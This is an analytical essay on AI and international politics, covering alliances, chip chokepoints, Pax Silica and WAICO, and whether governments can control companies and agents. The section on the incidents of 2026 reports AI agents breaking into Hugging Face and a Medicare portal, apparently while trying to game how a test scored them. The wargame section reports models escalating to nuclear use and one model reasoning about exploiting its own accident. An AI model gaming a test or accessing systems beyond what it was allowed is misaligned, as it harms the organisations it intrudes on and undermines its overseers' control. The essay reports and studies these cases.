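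The United Arab Emirates has moved closer to the leader, the United States. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. A year later the American and Emirati governments announced plans for an AI campus there with up to five gigawatts of power. The Emirates resemble the states Schroeder described, which joined the stronger side for profit. But they had money and energy and wanted to own data centres, and the best chips happened to be American. They also kept trading with China, so one could just as well call their policy hedging.

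Japan and the Netherlands imposed their own restrictions on chip-making equipment in 2023, which helped the United States limit China's access to it. Walt would expect this of Japan, which is near China and has a territorial dispute with it. The restrictions fit poorly with Waltz's theory, since he would expect third countries to favour the weaker side. American pressure is another possible explanation, and it might be enough to explain the decision of the Netherlands, which is far from China.

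No major country seems to have aligned with China because it feared American AI. This is only modest evidence against Waltz's prediction about third countries, because he expected that with only two leading powers, what each built at home would matter more than its allies. The Elmans would add that a theory about how states generally behave can survive some exceptions.

What middle powers do next will probably depend on how AI develops. Segal thinks they may never catch up if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly. In that case, Brooks and Wohlforth would expect these countries to stop trying and make the best deal they could with the leader. But He and colleagues expect AI to spread, giving more influence to smaller states, companies and other groups. They accept that one great power or coalition might gain sole control of some foolproof means of attack, but think this unlikely in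 the near term because advanced technologies spread so fast. If they are right, middle powers have good reason to keep investing and avoid committing to either side.

### Counting AI power

Whether states are balancing against the leader depends on who is ahead, which is hard to say for AI. By Segal's figures, the United States had five times China's computing performance in AI chip clusters but less than three times as many notable models. Somebody has to decide which models are notable, and a data centre in Abu Dhabi that runs American models on American chips could count towards either the United States or the United Arab Emirates.

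Combining the measures requires a judgement about how much each one matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that country A has 80 percent of the computing power that it and country B hold between them, but only 40 percent of the practical use of AI. If computing power gets 90 percent of the weight, A's share of their combined AI power is

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 percent,

and it looks dominant. If computing power gets only 20 percent of the weight, A's share is 48 percent and it is slightly behind. Someone who expects superintelligence soon would choose something like the first weighting, and someone who agrees with Ding about diffusion would choose something like the second.

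The right weights may also change. CSET argues that analysts can mislead themselves by asking only how much AI will improve what a country already has, such as by making its aircraft or businesses 10 percent faster. Major inventions also change which assets are valuable. Railways benefited countries rich in the materials for steel, and AI that needs a lot of data may favour authoritarian governments that already collect it on their citizens. Even a precise index of today's sources of power could therefore measure the wrong things.

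Such errors matter because governments act on their estimates. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. He accelerated American missile programmes soon after taking office. By the autumn of 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles. The United States had been balancing against a lead that didn't exist, and its build-up left the Soviet Union much further behind. Many historians think this was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

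A similar mistake about AI could be harder to correct, because satellite images can show how many missile launchers a rival has but not how good its unreleased models are. A government that overestimates a rival's lead could start a build-up or come to see a preventive attack as necessary. One that underestimates its rival could be left unprepared, or could press a rival that is stronger than it seems. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right that states give up balancing when a lead looks unbeatable, then when the true gap is close to that point, even a small error could lead a government to give up a contest it could still have won or spend heavily on one it had already lost.

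## Do alliances work for AI as they do for defence?

A government that can't match the leader in AI may turn to its allies for help. Allies can offer each other different things in AI than in defence, and they have different reasons to let each other down. It is still natural to expect existing alliances to cover AI, because many of the countries that matter most to AI already have defence treaties with the United States.

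States in a defence alliance promise help publicly because rivals are more likely to believe a promise that would damage a state's reputation if broken. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) that allies still fear both abandonment, meaning that the ally won't help when needed, and entrapment, meaning that the ally will drag them into a conflict over interests they don't share. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. A government that proves its loyalty is less likely to be abandoned, but its ally may become bolder and start a war that involves them both.

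Snyder thought that Western Europe had less reason to fear abandonment in the Cold War than the allies of 1914 had, because the United States had too much at stake to let the Soviet Union take over the continent. This reassurance is weaker for AI, because the United States would lose far less if an ally switched to Chinese models than if a Chinese army occupied the country.

### What allies could share

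| What allies share | Abandonment | Entrapment |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | An ally keeps selling to the rival and takes the business | A country's firms lose customers over someone else's quarrel |
| Chip supply | A supplier cuts off deliveries | The rival retaliates against the supplier |
| Access to frontier models | The leader delays or withdraws access | The ally has to take the leader's side to keep access |
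| Data centres on allied soil | The owner shuts off its computers | The site becomes a target |
| Joint research | One partner keeps the results | A partner shares the danger of a project it doesn't control |

Abandonment can be gradual in AI. If NATO ignored an invasion of one of its members, everyone would know within days. A company that gave foreign customers each new model six months late might not break any promise, and the customers might not know that a better model existed.

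A disloyal member also harms export controls more than it harms a common defence. An alliance is only slightly weaker if a small ally spends too little on its army, but a ban on selling a machine may achieve very little if one country keeps selling it. The Netherlands restricted some exports in 2023, yet China still accounted for nearly half of machine sales in the first half of 2024 at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making equipment. Some of this was probably stockpiling by Chinese firms that expected stricter rules.

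### Suppliers the United States can't soon replace

The chip supply chain gives a few allies far more leverage than they have in defence. American companies design most of the world's AI chips but depend on other countries to make them.

ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. By most estimates, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, including Nvidia's. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the American firm Micron makes some. Japanese companies supply nearly all of the light-sensitive coating used with EUV machines.

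Military forces add up, so an alliance that loses a member with 2 percent of its troops keeps the other 98 percent. Chip production, however, needs every step. Without ASML's EUV machines, nobody could equip a new factory for the most advanced chips. Existing factories could continue until their machines needed parts and servicing. ASML took more than ten years to get from its first EUV prototypes to machines ready for volume production, so even a well-funded American replacement would probably take years.

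But the suppliers can't use this leverage freely, because they also depend on the United States. ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its EUV machines. The United States also claims legal authority over some foreign products made with American technology, and in 2020 it used that authority to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also rely on American military support. A Japanese government would be very reluctant to withhold chemicals from the United States when American troops help protect Japan.

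Suppliers can more easily use their leverage to resist a demand than to make one. When the Netherlands joined the American-led initiative Pax Silica in June 2026, its trade minister criticised proposed American legislation that would make it hard for ASML even to service machines already in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*. He said this could hurt Dutch companies and even national security. His complaint is an example of the fear of entrapment. The Dutch agree with the United States about keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands, but they don't want Washington to decide how far they go.

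Some Taiwanese worry that the United States will be less likely to defend Taiwan if it depends less on TSMC's factories there. As TSMC builds more factories in Arizona, the United States becomes less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan, but it may also have less reason to prevent one.

### Interdependence as a weapon

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how states can use economic ties to coerce one another. Global networks tend to develop hubs that nearly everyone has to use, so the dependence is lopsided. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what others are doing (the "panopticon effect") or to deny them access (the "chokepoint effect"). Liberal theorists, by contrast, had often expected trade to restrain states by making them depend on one another.

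Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist financing. In 2012 SWIFT cut off many Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and Europe.

Both effects could occur in AI. The chip supply chain is full of chokepoints. A company that runs a model for a foreign ministry may also be able to see the diplomats' queries, unless contracts or technical safeguards prevent this.

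China has chokepoints of its own, including rare earths. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of the company's chips, and European carmakers began to run short of these cheap, simple components. In November, the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control. The Netherlands was vulnerable to this pressure even though it makes the world's most advanced chip-making machines.

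Allies also use chokepoints against each other. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals it exported to South Korea for making chips and displays. Japan cited security concerns. South Korean companies looked for other suppliers and their government paid to develop domestic ones, which made the country less dependent on Japan. A threat to cut off supplies may therefore be most useful before it is carried out.

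Pax Silica's organisers borrow this language. *The Netherlands joins US-led push to secure AI and chip supply chains* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that they present it as a response to the "weaponization of interdependence". Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads it, said at India's signing that "we say no to weaponized dependency" (The Tribune, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*). But the United States did much the same when it used Huawei's dependence on TSMC against the company. A country that replaces Chinese suppliers with American ones will still be dependent, though it may reasonably prefer to depend on a country whose interests are closer to its own.

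### What governments have signed

The State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. Seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026 and 35 countries that had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI.

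The declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, is mostly about investment and trade. The signatories list frontier models, chips, minerals and energy as areas for partnership, and say they will "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners. They agree that it is important to coordinate enforcement of their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each government still decides its own export controls. No signatory has to supply another, or help one that a rival has cut off. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* confirms that the declaration is non-binding and requires no payments, although the United States has set up a $250 million fund for infrastructure and critical minerals.

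Taiwan has endorsed the Pax Silica declaration but hasn't signed it. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* lists it as a "participating non-signatory". The United States has also had no defence treaty with Taiwan since 1980, so the most important maker of AI chips is formally outside both kinds of alliance.

Ten participants went a little further on 15 November 2026 in the San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They called protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and resolved to set up working groups, with five proposed on subjects such as supply chains and security. Japan and South Korea signed, but the Netherlands and the European Union did not. According to a footnote, some participants take "super intelligence", a term the declaration uses repeatedly, to mean artificial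 intelligence, so the declaration is not an agreement about AI vastly better than people.

Parts of the wording resemble a defence treaty. The signatories affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". Under Article 5 of NATO's treaty, by contrast, members agree to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all and to assist the victim, though each decides what help to give. In a comparable promise for AI, members would state what they would do if, for example, China stopped selling minerals to one of them.

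China's counterpart has a more formal structure. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote international cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its founders include Russia, Belarus, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that in November, when there were 38 founding members, China became the first to approve the agreement.

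The organisation's planned work is also very different from collective defence. The RCC, which coordinates communications policy among former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as technical standards, compatibility between systems and support for open-source AI. This work could still give China influence. If dozens of countries adopted standards that suited Chinese products, their companies would find it easier to buy from China and harder to switch to other suppliers.

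Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement about three weeks later. No country could have joined both NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Both AI groupings are closer to trade and standards bodies than to alliances, and a country that belongs to both can put off choosing between them.

### Who gets the chips and the models

Early access to a powerful model could greatly help an ally. If the model is good at finding software flaws, a few weeks' head start would let the ally repair its hospitals' and power companies' systems before attackers got anything similar.

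Britain has had this kind of access. In late 2024 its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, worked with its American counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The companies gave this access voluntarily. Testing a model is also much less useful to Britain than having a copy, because it could keep using a copy if relations got worse.

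The United States came closest to formally ranking its allies in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published rules on exporting AI chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers that make up a trained model). Eighteen countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, would have faced few restrictions. Poland and Portugal would have faced limits on the number of chips they could import, even though the United States has promised to defend both as members of NATO. The Trump administration withdrew the rules in May 2025, before most of them took effect.

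Access may now depend more on what a country has done for Washington recently. A headline listed in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the United States relaxed chip restrictions on the United Arab Emirates after Emirati support in the Iran conflict. In The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), Helberg praised the Emirates' courage and said "current events" had made the two countries' AI partnership even more meaningful. If the United States rewards support in a war with chips, countries that want them have more reason to join the next war, which is how entrapment happens.

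Hosting AI infrastructure carries a similar risk. The Philippines plans a 4,000-acre industrial hub under Pax Silica, and local activists have objected that it could become a target in a regional conflict. A Philippine official said in May 2026 that the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, which his government refused. Helberg denied that the United States had sought immunity. A host government can cut the power to a data centre if its owner breaks a promise, but it may not be able to run the computers without the owner's software and passwords.

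### Would a leader keep its promise to share?

Troops made American promises of defence believable in the Cold War, but nothing obvious would do the same for a promise to share the benefits of AI. The leader in AI would have to keep that promise for years, and could gradually share less.

A simple calculation suggests when a self-interested leader would keep sharing. Suppose sharing costs the leader *s* a year and it has promised to share for *H* years. In return, its ally supplies something worth *m* a year, which the leader would need *T* years to replace. If the leader broke its promise, the ally would stop supplying it. Ignoring interest and reputation, the leader does better by keeping the promise if

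*mT* > *sH*.

With invented values of 2 for *s*, 20 years for *H* and 10 for *m*, the promise is worth keeping as long as a replacement would take more than four years. If a replacement takes six years, breaking the promise costs 60 and saves 40. If advanced AI and robots cut that time to one year, breaking it costs only 10 and still saves 40.

So an ally's leverage could disappear just as the benefits it was promised became most valuable. Allies therefore face the commitment problem too. An ally that foresees this should ask for things it can keep, such as chips, part-ownership of AI companies or its own copies of powerful models, rather than a share of future benefits. The leader may refuse because more copies would make the models easier to steal. Concern for its reputation should make the leader more likely to keep its promises than this reasoning implies, though that concern may weaken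 if it expects never to need allies again.

The history of the atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent for sharing technology between allies. British scientists contributed to the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. In 1946 Congress passed a law that barred the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. Many members of Congress did not know about the secret wartime agreements. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and later a hydrogen bomb. The United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had shown it could develop these weapons alone.

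A promise of protection might become more credible if the ally making it gained superintelligence. People doubt extended deterrence because a defender may have to risk its own cities to save someone else's. If superintelligence gave the United States an almost perfect missile defence, defending Japan would be much less dangerous, and an attacker would have more reason to believe that Americans would do it. But only American goodwill would then protect Japan from the United States. Japan might accept this more calmly than China would, since it has lived with a far stronger ally for decades. Still, Japan has had some influence over the United States because the Americans needed its bases and industry, and a superintelligent economy might need neither.

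The period before then could be more dangerous for allies. If China wanted to sabotage an American project, it might attack a data centre in a smaller country because it expected weaker retaliation, even if that country had no say in the project.

### Combining, or choosing whom to depend on

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers have to act together, because those that negotiate alone with a dominant power do so from weakness. For AI, the strength of that case depends a lot on what they pool.

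Countries other than the United States and China wouldn't get very far by pooling their computers. According to figures Segal gives for May 2025, they had about 10 percent of the world's computing performance in AI chip clusters between them, less than China had by itself. They would do better to pool their leverage over the supply chain. If Washington asks the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea separately for stricter controls on China, it can offer each a private deal or threaten each with tariffs. If the three negotiated together, they could ask for guaranteed access to American models in return.

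Countries can also build a real competitor by combining their efforts. Airbus began in 1970 as a joint project of European countries whose aircraft makers were each too small to compete with Boeing. It first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. That was fast enough for airliners, but an AI project is very unlikely to have 33 years to catch up.

The main difficulty is that each member can usually gain by making its own deal, as the United Arab Emirates has done. Japan and South Korea, which would be essential to any group of chip suppliers, were restricting trade with each other only a few years ago. Most of the possible members also depend on the United States for defence, so Washington could respond to pressure over chips by raising doubts about its military commitments.

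People who doubt that middle powers can combine effectively think these countries must really choose between depending on the United States and depending on China. Some writers compare such dependence to life under an empire. Segal is doubtful about AI sovereignty partly because building models may keep requiring enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital. Middle powers facing this choice still have some room to bargain. DWealth News' *Has AI Changed the Global Order?* suggests that countries such as India and Brazil may combine American chips with Chinese models and European expertise in regulation, without permanently joining either side.

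European governments are joining Pax Silica while also trying to depend less on foreign technology. The Dutch government said in *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026) that joining would bring jobs and investment and help the country keep its leading role in chips. Nine days after signing, it published an international AI strategy in which it called dependence on non-European AI providers an economic and security vulnerability, as DWealth News reports. When the European Union signed, the European Commission said in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that working with partners would contribute to Europe's "tech sovereignty", and mentioned its own new plan to make chip supplies more resilient. The two policies are compatible as long as the United States cares more about having capable partners than about keeping customers who depend on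 it.

Open-weight models are a cheaper kind of insurance, because a government can keep any it has downloaded, but companies can stop releasing newer ones. If AI spreads like electricity, a year-old model will still be good enough for most of a country's offices and hospitals, and its government need not worry much about who its allies are. But if progress is so fast that a six-month lead is decisive, a year-old model will do little to protect the country from whoever has the newest one.

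## Do the concepts hold when companies and AI agents act on their own?

A country that depends on American models needs promises that Washington can keep, but private companies own the models. Theories of deterrence and alliances usually avoid this difficulty by treating each state as a single actor that has one set of aims and controls its own weapons, which scholars call the unitary-state assumption. Few of them think it is literally true. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, attributed much of what both superpowers did to the routines of their armed forces and to bargaining among officials. Many theorists kept the assumption because it simplified their theories and because governments did control the weapons that mattered most.

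Deterrence works only if whoever receives a threat can stop the act it is meant to prevent, and whoever offers an assurance can keep it. If private companies build the most powerful AI, a government may be able to do neither. Deterrence also requires governments to infer a rival's intentions from its actions. If an AI system acts without orders, its actions may reveal nothing about anyone's intentions.

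### Who can promise restraint?

Suppose China offered to slow its AI development if the United States did the same. The president could accept, but Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors would have to slow down.

So far Washington has asked much less of them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of oversight: controls that monitor a company's models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,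 called it only "a start". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who counts as an independent auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points open. The omission would matter even more to a rival government, which would struggle to tell a thorough audit from a lenient one.

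Even a perfectly audited accord would not reassure China much, because no company agreed to stop at any level of capability. The signatories agreed to ensure that their models don't hack or access other systems "in unintended ways", but that doesn't cover anything a company does on purpose for the Pentagon. Washington's other arrangement is even less reassuring, because China wouldn't be able to read its limits. In August the White House and the companies discussed a framework for government review of frontier models before launch, with no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

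The nearest Chinese counterpart is an older set of safety commitments, which seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. A government-backed industry alliance organised the commitments. The companies promised to test their models for dangers and to be more open about them but, like the American companies, did not promise to stop.

Voluntary promises are also fragile when several companies have to keep them. Suppose six companies promise to slow down, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its promise. The chance that all six do so is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because a company that saw a competitor speed up would have a strong reason to do the same.

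### How much control governments have

A government can make a promise on its companies' behalf if it can force them to comply. Segal considers the stable relationship between the Communist Party and China's technology firms one of the country's advantages. The Party has shown that it can discipline them. In 2020 regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. But the Party's ability to punish companies does not necessarily mean that it can direct their research or know what they will produce. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund.

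The American government has strong powers too, including export controls and a law that lets the president make companies fill government orders first. It has more trouble getting firms to accept its aims, as its dispute with Anthropic showed. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which Segal sees as an apparent attempt to punish it and intimidate others. He also quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country. But the companies are less independent than that comparison suggests, because they can't tax or conscript anyone and their investors can leave.

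If Beijing can stop DeepSeek from doing something, its promise to do so is more credible, but Washington will also be more likely to treat anything DeepSeek does as Chinese state policy. The United States has less control over its companies, so it can more plausibly say that one acted alone, but its promises about what that company will do are less credible. Chinese leaders might not believe that the company acted alone either, because the US government used Anthropic's model in a war while in dispute with the company.

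### Whom should a rival threaten?

Lonergan notes that a private company can be the target of deterrence, and that its interests may differ from its government's. A company may be easier to deter than a state, because it has no army and because a government that fears domination may keep going after losses that would bankrupt a company.

Some companies are also exposed in ways their governments are not. Elon Musk runs both xAI and Tesla, which has a large factory in Shanghai, so China could put pressure on xAI by threatening Tesla. It has less commercial leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't offer their models in China. The United States has tried commercial pressure on Chinese firms, with limited results. It put the developer Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, but Zhipu has continued to release competitive models.

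If China threatened to attack an American company's data centres, the company might want to give in. But the attack would be on American territory, so the US government would decide how to respond. It might forbid the company to stop its AI project, or it might take over the project itself, which is probably the outcome China would want least.

### The East India Company

Companies have been strategic actors before. The East India Company, which England chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia, came to govern much of India with an army of more than 200,000 men. From 1749 to 1754 it fought the French East India Company in southern India by backing rival Indian rulers, although Britain and France were officially at peace. The French company recalled its governor, and the two sides agreed to a truce. So companies could fight each other without drawing their governments into a general war, though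 Britain and France were at war again by 1756, largely over other disputes.

The British government found the East India Company hard to restrain. An act of 1784 declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy" of the nation, and created a government board to supervise the company, but the conquests continued. A letter could take about six months to reach India, so officials there could often act first and explain later.

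AI companies are much weaker than the East India Company was in most respects. No charter lets them make war, they hold no territory, and officials can reach their headquarters within hours. The comparison works better for information. The East India Company's men knew more about India than ministers in London did, and Segal argues that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than the officials who regulate it. Even with the companies close by, officials can't forbid activities they don't know about. Segal also warns that a company with superintelligence might be able to launch cyberattacks or build new weapons to seize power. Such a company would have the armed strength that AI companies now lack, which would make the comparison closer.

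### The incidents of 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can do things that nobody at the company running them intended or noticed. The East India Company's employees, by contrast, knew what they were doing and could be recalled and held accountable.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out.

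In another case, OpenAI agents gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

### If the victim had been a rival

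None of these incidents caused a crisis between governments, but a similar one could. Suppose the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry and Chinese investigators had traced the intrusion to an American company in July. Washington would have truthfully said that it ordered nothing, and the company would have truthfully said that it knew of no such attack. When the company admitted in September that its agents were responsible, Beijing might well have concluded that both had lied, and it would have been slower to believe the next denial.

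China would have to trace the attack, which is hard even when sabotage is deliberate, and also work out whether any person had ordered it.

A government might also read a demand into an intrusion when none was intended, as when AI agents enter a ministry's computers without anyone directing them to. If Washington had recently warned Beijing about a Chinese AI project, Beijing could easily take such an intrusion for the first act of sabotage in a campaign to stop the project.

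Real accidents would also make deliberate attacks easier to disguise. Suppose a country finds ten intrusions a year by a rival's agents, and eight are accidents, but it can't tell which. If it retaliated every time, it would be punishing an accident four times out of five, so it might decide not to retaliate at all. The rival could then add six deliberate intrusions and call them accidents too. Half of the sixteen intrusions would now be deliberate, and the country still couldn't identify them.

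A threat of retaliation can't deter agents that nobody has told about it, or that pursue their task regardless, but it could still make governments and companies supervise their agents more carefully. In a 1949 precedent, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had killed 44 British sailors. The court didn't establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. This standard would be hard to apply to the first two months of the Medicare case, when OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, but it would fit the delay between August and September better.

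Lonergan accepts that deliberately using autonomous systems to carry out a threat can make it more credible, because an opponent can't count on someone losing their nerve. But a threat also needs an assurance that it won't be carried out if the opponent complies, and autonomy can undermine that assurance. If a state can't call its agents off, or its rival doubts that it can, the rival may see no point in complying.

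### States have handled accidents before

The problem is less new than it may seem, because governments have already dealt with military acts that their leaders had not authorized or said were accidental. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Kennedy and Khrushchev reached a settlement the next day. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington blamed faulty maps, which many Chinese did not believe, but the dispute ended in apologies and compensation. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons but did not fire back.

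Governments have also shown restraint in responding to computer attacks. In 2017, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine spread around the world and did billions of dollars of damage. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia, and Washington imposed sanctions.

These cases are good evidence that an accident need not lead to war, even when the victim doubts the explanation. An intrusion that kills nobody also leaves more time to investigate than a missile does. The cases are less reassuring about frequent accidents, because leaders dealt with one stray missile or one bombed embassy at a time, and each event was over before they had to decide what to do. They haven't yet faced hundreds of agents that might still be active in their networks while they decide how to respond.

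How governments handled the accidents also depended on someone admitting them. India acknowledged its mistake within two days, but the Medicare disclosure took about three months. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they can report only what companies have noticed and told them. A law requiring companies to report incidents within days would therefore make the channel more useful than another voluntary agreement would.

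### Language models in simulated crises

AI could also affect a crisis by advising leaders. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Even if humans do stay in control, officials may ask a model to compare their options. Researchers have tried to find out what models might recommend by having them play national leaders.

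An early study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put several AI models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Developers have long since replaced those models.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own, and then chose what it would actually do. Its options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move before choosing.

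At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. In the one exception, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. The table shows how often each model crossed these thresholds and how often it won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
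| Threatened all-out nuclear war | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, with no deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 threats and other moves at the nuclear level. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly.

Payne also gave nuclear-level moves a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent saw only the result. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from such accidents, though the moves it had chosen were already extreme. The models sometimes tried to use their own accidents to their advantage. After one, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and that this could be useful. A human government could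 reason the same way after an accident by its AI agents, and might then delay explaining what had happened.

The rules of the game explain some of these alarming results, because using a nuclear weapon could help a player win. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a side won by gaining enough of it. The models could lose troops and missiles, but not voters or families. Payne's instructions also described one leader as a risk-taker and told some players that their opportunity might not come again.

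The 25 percent figure is also a poor measure of deterrence. It counts what happened after one side had made a nuclear move, usually to force the other back, so it is closer to a measure of compellence. If the risk of retaliation kept a model from attacking, the count would not include that case.

Jensen and colleagues tested models with no opponent to beat and no territory to win. They wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to recommend one of a fixed set of options. In scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 percent of the time. Gemini was the most likely to recommend actual use, but did so in only 1.9 percent of its answers. The two studies measure different things, so we can't tell from the gap between their results exactly how much Payne's rules mattered, but the gap makes it hard to argue that language models simply favour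 nuclear war.

How much the models' answers vary may matter more than the averages. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Another study they describe found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

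Neither study shows how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons on a model's advice. Payne had no human players for comparison, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates. An earlier American–Chinese wargame included human experts, but it had no nuclear options. Language models could be more aggressive than the experts in that game. Real leaders would also have advisers who disagreed with the model, and good reasons to distrust it.

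The studies are better evidence about how to test a model before an official relies on it. GPT-5.2 seemed too cautious in games without a deadline, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with one. A defence ministry can test its own systems with different deadlines and wordings, but it can't test a rival's because it probably won't know which model the rival is using or what instructions the model has been given.

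## Can rivals limit AI as they limited nuclear weapons?

Governments that fear each other's AI systems could agree to limit them. The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons though they trusted each other very little, so distrust alone doesn't rule out an agreement on AI.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that enemies have good reasons to cooperate over weapons, because cooperation can make war less likely, make it less destructive if it comes, and reduce spending on preparing for it. Their definition of arms control included informal restraint and better communication, so a hotline qualifies even though it removes no weapons.

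### Two nuclear proposals

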